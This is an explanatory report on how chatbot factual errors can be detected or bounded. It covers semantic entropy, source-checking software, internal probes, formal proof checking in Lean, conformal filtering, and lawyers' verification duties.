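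Omissions are even harder to spot because there is no statement to check. When one scientist asked about the main limitations of a method, the model discussed the computing time it needed but left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially. Another scientist worried that readers who had not studied a paper closely would never know that an answer had left out an important section.

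## Can software find the errors instead?

Software can find many of a chatbot's errors, but every current method misses some and flags some correct statements. Some programs ask the chatbot the same question several times and look for disagreement, some check each claim against sources, and others examine the model's internal activity. Source checking loses the most accuracy on obscure topics, because there are fewer sources. The other methods seem to work nearly as well on obscure topics as on general ones, but they still miss more errors there because the model makes more.

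Most studies score detectors with AUROC, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers' confidence. For a detector, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the readers in that study scored about 0.6.

### Asking the same question several times

When a model lacks a fact, its guesses often change between attempts, as DeepSeek's did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of this variation that needs no sources or examples of errors.

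First, the model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Finally, the software measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (The full version uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers, but simple shares work about as well.)

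One of the paper's examples is sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets the mutated protein KRAS G12C. A model sometimes gave this target and sometimes a different mutation, G12D. The counts below are invented.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 G12C | 0 |
| 6 G12C, 3 G12D, 1 another protein | 0.90 |
| 10 different targets | 2.30 |
| 10 G12D | 0 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90. *HalluScan* (2026) divides this by the highest possible value, 2.30, to give 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chatbot could warn the user or decline to answer when the score exceeds a chosen limit. This would miss the error in the last row, because ten identical wrong answers get the same score as ten identical right ones.

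Grouping can also cause false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Checking a long answer takes more steps, since two biographies of the same person may just mention different details. Farquhar and colleagues had software split GPT-4's biographies into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared those answers with the original claim.

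Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Those models are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports between 0.72 and 0.84 for a small Gemma model, depending on the questions. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on four small open models, and semantic entropy scored only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering. They used five answers per question instead of ten and included multiple-choice and reading tests, which may explain part of the difference. A method based on the probabilities of the words in a single answer, which takes much less computing, scored 0.67 to 0.76.

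### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than chance. This gap follows almost directly from how they defined the two groups. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the total, so disagreement between a model's answers may become less useful for finding errors as models improve.

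Some repeated errors probably come from false claims in the training data, but a model can also make the same guess repeatedly. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered baseball each time, but he plays football. Perhaps the Japanese name made baseball the most likely guess. When models got a question wrong in all three attempts, they repeated a wrong answer 16% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

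Errors also become harder to detect once a long answer has gone wrong. The model continues from its own false statement, so later falsehoods that fit it can look natural. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four small Qwen models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a series, although the later ones were almost four times as common.

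A second model can help find errors, because different models rarely make the same mistake. Among the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. Models from different developers may lack many of the same facts, but they often give different answers when they do.

### Checking each claim against sources

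Checking an answer against a reliable source can catch errors even when the model repeats them. FActScore, from 2023, established the usual approach, which is to split an answer into claims that each state one fact, retrieve evidence for each claim and judge whether the evidence supports it. SAFE, from 2024, added Google searches. A language model writes a query for a claim, then uses the results to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

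SAFE receives only the short extracts on the search results page. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that no extract includes, so SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false claim because an extract is ambiguous.

The system built for HalluHard opens web pages and PDF files. It searches up to five times, stopping early if it has enough evidence, then selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for the final judgement. It agreed with human checkers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 82% for the older SAFE system. A general OpenAI model with web search reached 85%, took about as long as the HalluHard system and cost roughly three times as much.

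Software checks claims far more cheaply than people do. The human checkers took about ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers, because they had to understand the research papers first. The software's searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, not counting the cost of running the language model. Even so, checking every answer while a user waits is often impractical. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches.

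Obeso and colleagues also tested such a checker by planting 904 errors in Wikipedia passages and having Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates and other details using web searches. It caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed. In a separate check of 50 details from real model answers, it agreed with a human 84% of the time. The planted errors were a fairly easy test, since Wikipedia's subjects are usually well covered elsewhere.

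Even when the software has the right document, it makes more mistakes if that document is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on answers based on supplied text. All of them did much worse when the text was longer than 5,000 characters, or about two pages, as most court rulings and research papers are. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.09 to 0.23.

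### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model writes, its internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small program that learns to estimate from those numbers whether the model is making an error. In its simplest form, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers, w gives a weight to each one, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b using answers that people or software have already labelled as right or wrong.

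Obeso and colleagues used their web-search checker to label names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the labels. Once trained, a probe works without searches and can flag a doubtful name as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers, scored 0.71.

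Some detectors perform poorly even with access to a model's internal activity. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a probe trained on labelled answers scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, while another internal method that learns without labels scored 0.54 to 0.62. Users of most commercial chatbots cannot apply these methods because the developers do not give them access to this activity.

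Probes also have trouble with repeated errors, though less than semantic entropy does. Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on repeated ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It found that a model's internal activity mainly shows whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. When a strong but misleading association produces an error, the activity resembles correct recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made this kind of error when it attributed a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy.

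### Does a detector work in another field?

A probe trained on trivia would be of limited use to a lawyer if it recognised only errors about trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested for this limitation in "hallucination neurons", a tiny fraction of a model's internal units whose activity predicts errors. Earlier researchers had identified these neurons using general-knowledge questions.

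Vaddi and Vaddi took 1,000 questions from each of six fields and recorded the activity of five small open models. For each field, they trained a detector that picked out the most useful neurons, then tested it on all six fields. The table gives average AUROC across the five models.

| Field used for training | Tested on the same field | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.59 |
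| Law | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Finance | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Moral judgement | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Computer code | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Overall, the score fell from 0.783 within a field to 0.563 across fields, not far above chance. Some detectors did worse than chance in a new field. One trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it usually gave higher risk scores to right answers than to wrong ones.

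Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different fields involve different neurons, but the type of task changed with the field too. The general-knowledge questions asked for a short answer, the finance test asked whether a statement was positive or negative, and the code test asked whether a program had a security flaw. Law and science transferred best to each other, at 0.70 and 0.72, and both tests were multiple choice. The researchers suggest that the two fields share a style of reasoning, but the shared format could also explain the better transfer.

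Results from Tan and colleagues support the second explanation. Their science and trivia questions both asked for written answers. On varying errors, probes averaged 0.91 when tested on the subject they had been trained on and 0.89 when tested on the other. On repeated errors, the averages were 0.81 and 0.75. Changing the subject alone may therefore reduce a probe's performance only modestly, although two sets of questions are too few to be sure.

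Other evidence suggests that detectors need adjusting for each kind of task. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that errors in mathematics were easiest to detect in layers 30 and 31 of a model, and errors in history and counting in layers 14 to 16. But Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on invented names and details also detected wrong answers in mathematics. Anyone using an internal detector in a new field would need to test it there first.

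### Do the tools fail on the same topics as the models?

Disagreement does not seem to be much worse at finding errors on obscure topics. Darshan and colleagues tested four models on ordinary trivia questions and on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. All four repeated a smaller share of their errors on PopQA. The AUROC figures below follow from these results and combine repeated and varying errors.

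| | Repeated errors, trivia | Repeated errors, PopQA | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 16% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 59% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 65% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Detection improved for two models, stayed the same for one and got slightly worse for the fourth. A model with little information about a subject may not keep repeating the same wrong answer. The two sets of questions also differ in ways other than obscurity, so this is only indirect evidence of its effect. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, semantic entropy scored 0.84 on life-science questions and 0.79 on trivia, so technical subject matter is not an obstacle in itself.

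*SpanUQ* (2026) describes a trained detector that estimates how uncertain a model is about each part of a biography. The detector was only slightly less accurate on obscure people, with an AUROC of 0.937 for those whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views a month and 0.953 for those with more than 100,000. Because it predicts uncertainty, it may still miss false statements that the model is confident about.

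Software that checks statements against sources can struggle when little has been published on a subject. For example, GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles contained more unverifiable statements on subjects without a Wikipedia page than on those with one. Obeso and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the search found too little information, a rule that also flags true but poorly documented details. Accepting such details would let invented ones through. Paywalls cause the same problem, because software that can read only an article's abstract cannot confirm a figure given only in the results.

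The search may also fail. Many retrieval systems use a trained model to match questions with documents of similar meaning. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that such systems work mainly for names that were common in their training data. On simple questions about particular people and things, they did far worse than an older method that matches keywords. A checker that relies on them may therefore miss a page about an obscure subject.

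Even a detector that worked equally well on every topic would leave more errors in answers about obscure ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 details, and the detector catches 81% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the correct details, as Claude did with the altered Wikipedia passages.

| | 10 details wrong | 40 details wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 8 | 32 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 8 |
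| Correct details flagged | 14 | 10 |
| Share of unflagged details that are wrong | 2.5% | 13% |

The model makes few mistakes on familiar topics, so most warnings there are false alarms, and a detail without a warning is very likely to be right. On obscure topics, most warnings are justified, but about one in eight of the details without a warning is still wrong.

### When is automatic detection possible?

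Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that a detector that learns only from true statements cannot work in general. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector does not know which of them is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement would be true in any given world on the list, and whether the model could produce that statement. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

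Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can find the errors exactly when it could also work out which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that few collections of worlds allow this.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Number some statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown limit are. The model can produce every one. After seeing statements 1 to 1,000, the detector cannot tell whether statement 1,001 is false or just has not appeared yet, and it faces the same problem however long it waits. (The paper's own example uses worlds in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. That case is in fact solvable, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the unknown number.)

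The difficulty goes away if the detector receives every possible statement marked true or false, because it then only has to check whether the model can produce any of the false ones. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every such list of worlds.

The two results show little about how well a practical detector can perform. The proofs assume error-free labels, unlimited time and computing power, and a model that writes without a user's question. The detector judges the model as a whole, not individual answers. The negative result does not rule out a detector that is right most of the time, or one that looks up each claim in a reliable source. The positive result assumes that someone eventually labels every false statement the model could make, so people would still have to do the hardest work. Karbasi and colleagues do not calculate how many labelled errors a reliable detector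 would need.

Labelled errors can be scarce and expensive in specialised fields. For *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 replies from mental health chatbots. Each label needed agreement from three people or a ruling by a senior expert, and only 87 replies contained a hallucination. Leading language models used as judges were right just 52% of the time on counselling data, and one method based on disagreement found none of the hallucinations. Programs trained on the labelled replies did much better, with an F1 score of 0.72.

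Even the labels are open to doubt, because the human checkers often disagreed with the final verdicts. Their F1 scores averaged 0.54 overall, with nine licensed mental health professionals averaging 0.43 and 15 members of the public averaging 0.67. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection can still be reliable when some labels are wrong.

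## Can accuracy be guaranteed without checking everything?

For most of what chatbots write, nobody can be sure that an answer is free of errors without checking every claim, and even a full check can miss something. Mathematical proofs written for a computer to check are an exception, and answers copied from a verified database are a partial one. Statistical filters give a weaker assurance, for example that at least 80% of answers will contain no false claims, but this holds only on average and can fail on obscure topics.

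### How small error rates add up

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims and each has a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely, the chance that all 40 claims are right is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

More than half of such answers therefore contain at least one error. For 99% of them to be error-free, the model could get no more than about one claim in 4,000 wrong.

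Real errors are not independent. Zhou and colleagues, for example, found that legal agents' mistakes about deadlines and about appeals often occurred in the same attempt. If the errors in the example all fell in one-fifth of the answers, about 80% of the answers would be error-free and the rest would average four errors each. The claim error rate is 2% whether the errors are clustered or independent, so users cannot tell from that rate alone how many answers are safe to use.

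### What spot checks can find

A reader might check a few claims at random and trust the rest. The table shows how often this would miss every error in an answer with 40 claims.

| Claims checked | One error in the answer | Four errors in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 38 | 5% | 0% |

Spot checks work well for finding an answer with many errors, but a reader has to check almost everything to be fairly sure of catching a single wrong dose or date.

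Random checks can also measure a chatbot's general error rate. If someone checks 300 claims from many answers and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below about 1%, because a chatbot with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate. Showing that a chatbot makes at most one error in 4,000 claims would therefore take about 12,000 checks without an error.

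The result applies only to the mix of topics in the sample. If 270 of the 300 claims concerned familiar subjects and 30 concerned obscure ones, the upper limit for the obscure subjects would be about 10%, not 1%. Someone who used the chatbot only for obscure questions would have much weaker evidence of its accuracy than someone whose questions matched the sample's mix.

### Why full checking can still fail

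Suppose a person checks all 40 claims in every answer and catches 90% of the errors. The share of claims that are wrong falls from 2% to 0.2%, but about 8% of answers still contain an error (1 − 0.998⁴⁰). A second, equally good checker who missed different errors would reduce this to less than 1%, but in practice people tend to overlook the same kinds of error. Only one of the ten NASA scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues noticed invented citation details without help.

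Checkers can also disagree about what counts as an error. For 6.5% of the claims, the two postgraduate students who worked for Fan and colleagues disagreed even about whether the reference was correct. Checking each claim also doesn't show what an answer has left out.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can check an entire argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

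On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), an AI system wrote the proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one program checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another took about 28 minutes.

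The day after the release, mathematicians and programmers who use Lean certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

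Software did nearly all of this work, but only people could settle the first point. That was fairly easy here because the statement is only a couple of lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.

A formal statement can differ from the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The post's version is false because it refers to "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but no valid proof of it exists.

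Other statements take far longer to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. An AI system wrote the definitions, about 5,600 lines of them, that determine what the theorem's formal statement means. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions carefully.

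A reader can also overestimate what a proof covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

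Checking software can contain errors. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Using a second checker reduces this risk but does not remove it. According to the release notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different bug in nanoda.

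Breitner has since built a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. It was one of the programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The main remaining risk is that people have misunderstood the formal statement.

### Tests for software, and the limits of formal checking

Programmers have a weaker form of automatic checking. They can run a chatbot's code on examples whose correct results they know. Code that calls a function that does not exist will usually fail when the program reaches that line. But a wrong formula can pass every test if none of the examples exposes it.

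A proof can cover all the cases that tests leave out. In *Lean*, a talk given in March 2026, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into the Lean programming language. The translation passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. As in mathematics, such a proof applies only to the definition of "correct" that someone has written down.

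Some researchers want to extend this approach to law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft legal arguments in a formal language and that software reject any that fail its checks. This could work for a filing deadline, which follows from dates and written rules. It is much harder to see how software could prove that a delay was "reasonable", because that depends on a judge's opinion.

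Formal checking cannot catch most of the errors described so far. Logic alone cannot establish who wrote a court opinion, when a minor composer was born or what a medical guideline recommends, so someone has to look at the evidence.

### Answers that someone checked in advance

A chatbot could avoid factual errors by giving only answers that people had already verified, like the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues imagine. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes a system for Indian law that follows the same principle. The system stores legal information as a graph, a network of linked facts. It blocks any answer whose supporting links are missing from the graph, because its designers think a plausible answer that nobody can verify is worse than no answer.

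This moves the checking earlier. The answers can't be more accurate than the database, which needs updating whenever a court overrules a decision or a medical society revises its advice. The system also has to copy the stored answer exactly or check its own rewording, because a model can misstate a correct source.

Checking facts in advance saves the most work on popular questions. If verifying a fact takes five minutes and 1,000 people ask about it, that is 0.3 seconds of work per person. If only one person asks, checking in advance saves nothing. A verified database therefore saves the least work on rare facts, where chatbots are least reliable.

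### Deleting the doubtful claims

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a limit on how often it will be wrong in future. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to chatbots by deleting the claims most likely to be false. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model answers a sample of questions, and people mark each claim in the answers as true or false.
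2. Software gives each claim a confidence score. In one version, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that include the claim.
3. For each sample answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off score that would remove every false claim.
4. It chooses a single cut-off high enough for the desired share of the sample answers.
5. It deletes every claim below that cut-off from new answers and joins up the rest.

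To illustrate the third step, suppose an answer's four claims score 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim scoring 2 is false. The lowest safe cut-off is 3, which removes the false claim but also the true claim that scored 1.

For the fourth step, let n be the number of sample answers and α the share of new answers that may contain an error. The software sorts the sample cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes number

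k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 50 sample answers and α = 20%, k is 41. A new question from the same source also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible positions among the 50 sample cut-offs. The chance that the 41st cut-off is high enough for the new question is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

The same reasoning shows how many sample answers people have to check. With 50, the method can guarantee at most a level of 50/51, or about 98%. A 99% guarantee takes at least 99, and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999.

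Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, and checked 50 answers by hand for each of three kinds of question. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted about a quarter of the claims.

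The deleted claims were often the most specific ones. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations. It kept more general statements, such as that he had written for *The Globe and Mail*. The shorter text is safer, but a specialist may need the details it leaves out.

People still have to check the sample, though not each new answer, and at the 80% level one in five answers may contain an error. Small samples add uncertainty. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeated the procedure with different random halves of their data, the share of fully correct answers typically varied by about 9 percentage points.

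### Why an average guarantee can fail on rare topics

The guarantee covers the whole mix of questions, not each kind of question separately. Suppose that 80% of questions concern familiar subjects and 20% concern obscure ones. If 95% of the filtered answers about familiar subjects are free of errors, but only 70% of those about obscure subjects are, the overall figure is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

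The system meets a 90% guarantee, but a user who asks only about obscure subjects gets errors in 30% of answers.

Those figures are invented, but *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found the same pattern in real data. Even after filtering, answers were much less likely to be fully correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data.

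One remedy is to set the cut-off so that the guarantee holds within each of several groups, such as medical specialties. This requires enough checked answers from every group, which are hardest to collect for rare topics. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

The filter can also delete most of an answer. At the 90% level, the original method kept an average of only 24% of the claims in GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by combining several confidence scores.

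They also tried varying the guarantee level from one answer to the next. Their system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the chance that none of the remaining claims is false. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the system could keep almost the whole answer with a 63% guarantee, but a 90% guarantee would have meant deleting almost all of it.

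The reported chances ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the answers were free of errors. A reported chance of 63% is a useful reason to check the answer, but few patients would regard it as a guarantee.

### Can checking cancel the time saved?

The two students spent ten hours checking about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, or about five minutes per claim. At that speed, checking an answer with 40 claims would take more than three hours, though most claims in everyday answers are quicker to check than claims about research papers.

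Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) that the effort of checking can cancel the benefit of AI in legal work. He reasons that language models have no connection to reality and that users cannot see how the models reach their answers. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty, including a duty not to mislead the court, so they must check AI output by hand. The more they use it, the more they have to check. He concludes that AI's net value to them is often negligible.

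*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) offers this as a hypothesis, not a measurement. Yuvaraj supports it partly with now-outdated error rates that Magesh and colleagues measured in legal research tools in 2024. He does not expect automatic checkers to solve the problem, because they may share the same flaws, according to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*.

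*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the Canadian legal website Slaw, rejects the idea of a paradox. It argues that lawyers already check everything, including memos by junior colleagues, and that editing a reasonable draft is faster than writing from a blank page. It adds that people also misstate cases and copy old citations without reading them. It says Yuvaraj has no data on how long any of this takes, but it gives no timings of its own.

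A lawyer who commented on the article pointed out that an invented case takes unusually long to check. The person checking cannot stop on finding it, as they could with a real case, so they have to keep searching until they are sure it does not exist.

A rough calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a memo contains 40 claims, drafting it with AI takes half an hour, and checking each claim takes five minutes. The total is 3 hours and 50 minutes. A lawyer who would otherwise need eight hours saves more than half that time, but one who knows the subject well enough to write the memo in three hours loses 50 minutes.

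Automatic tools could reduce the time spent on simple checks, such as confirming that a case exists. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI systems on checking legal citations. One system found several errors in documents that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use, which supports Slaw's point about human mistakes.

Cheaper drafting may still lead people to file more documents, which would increase the total amount of checking. If the number of filings doubled while the error rate fell by a third, courts would receive a third more errors.

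### Matching the check to the stakes

Not every claim deserves five minutes of checking. As Law Journal Newsletters (2026) puts it, checking costs little for low-stakes tasks and a great deal for core legal work. If a check would reliably reveal an error, it is worth making when

chance of an error × harm the error would do > cost of the check

For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, a five-minute check costs $25. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the check is worthwhile when an error would do more than $1,250 of harm. If the chance is 30%, as it might be on an obscure topic, the threshold falls to about $83.

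Penalties make an error worse for the person who failed to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers continue to check AI-written documents because fines, negligence claims and damage to their reputation would be worse for them than the work of checking. Courts have still found hundreds of fabricated citations in lawyers' filings, so this incentive does not always work.

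### What courts and professional bodies require

American courts have mostly applied existing rules to chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* used this rule and the court's general powers to penalise the lawyers for not verifying ChatGPT's citations. Some federal judges have since required lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have checked the results.

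Under the American Bar Association's main guidance, Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and honesty towards the court apply to their use of generative AI. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that professional bodies in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina have also told lawyers to understand what these tools can and cannot do before using them for clients.

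Rules in other countries have a similar effect. Indian lawyers have the same basic duties under laws that do not mention AI. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala barred the state's district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning. They may use it for translation and administration if someone verifies the output. Yuvaraj mentions a British judge who warned that lawyers might face criminal liability for giving a court false information from AI.

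Not all of these rules require lawyers to check everything. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking if earlier tests of a tool give a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Most lawyers do not have such evidence. A tool that quotes cases accurately may still overstate what they decided, and its performance can change even when its name and version number stay the same.

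According to the same paper, a signed certificate shows that a lawyer reviewed a document, but not that the review was effective. To show that a tool's error rate is below about 1%, the lawyer would need to check 300 claims for a single type of task, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per claim. The lawyer might have to repeat these checks whenever the model changed.
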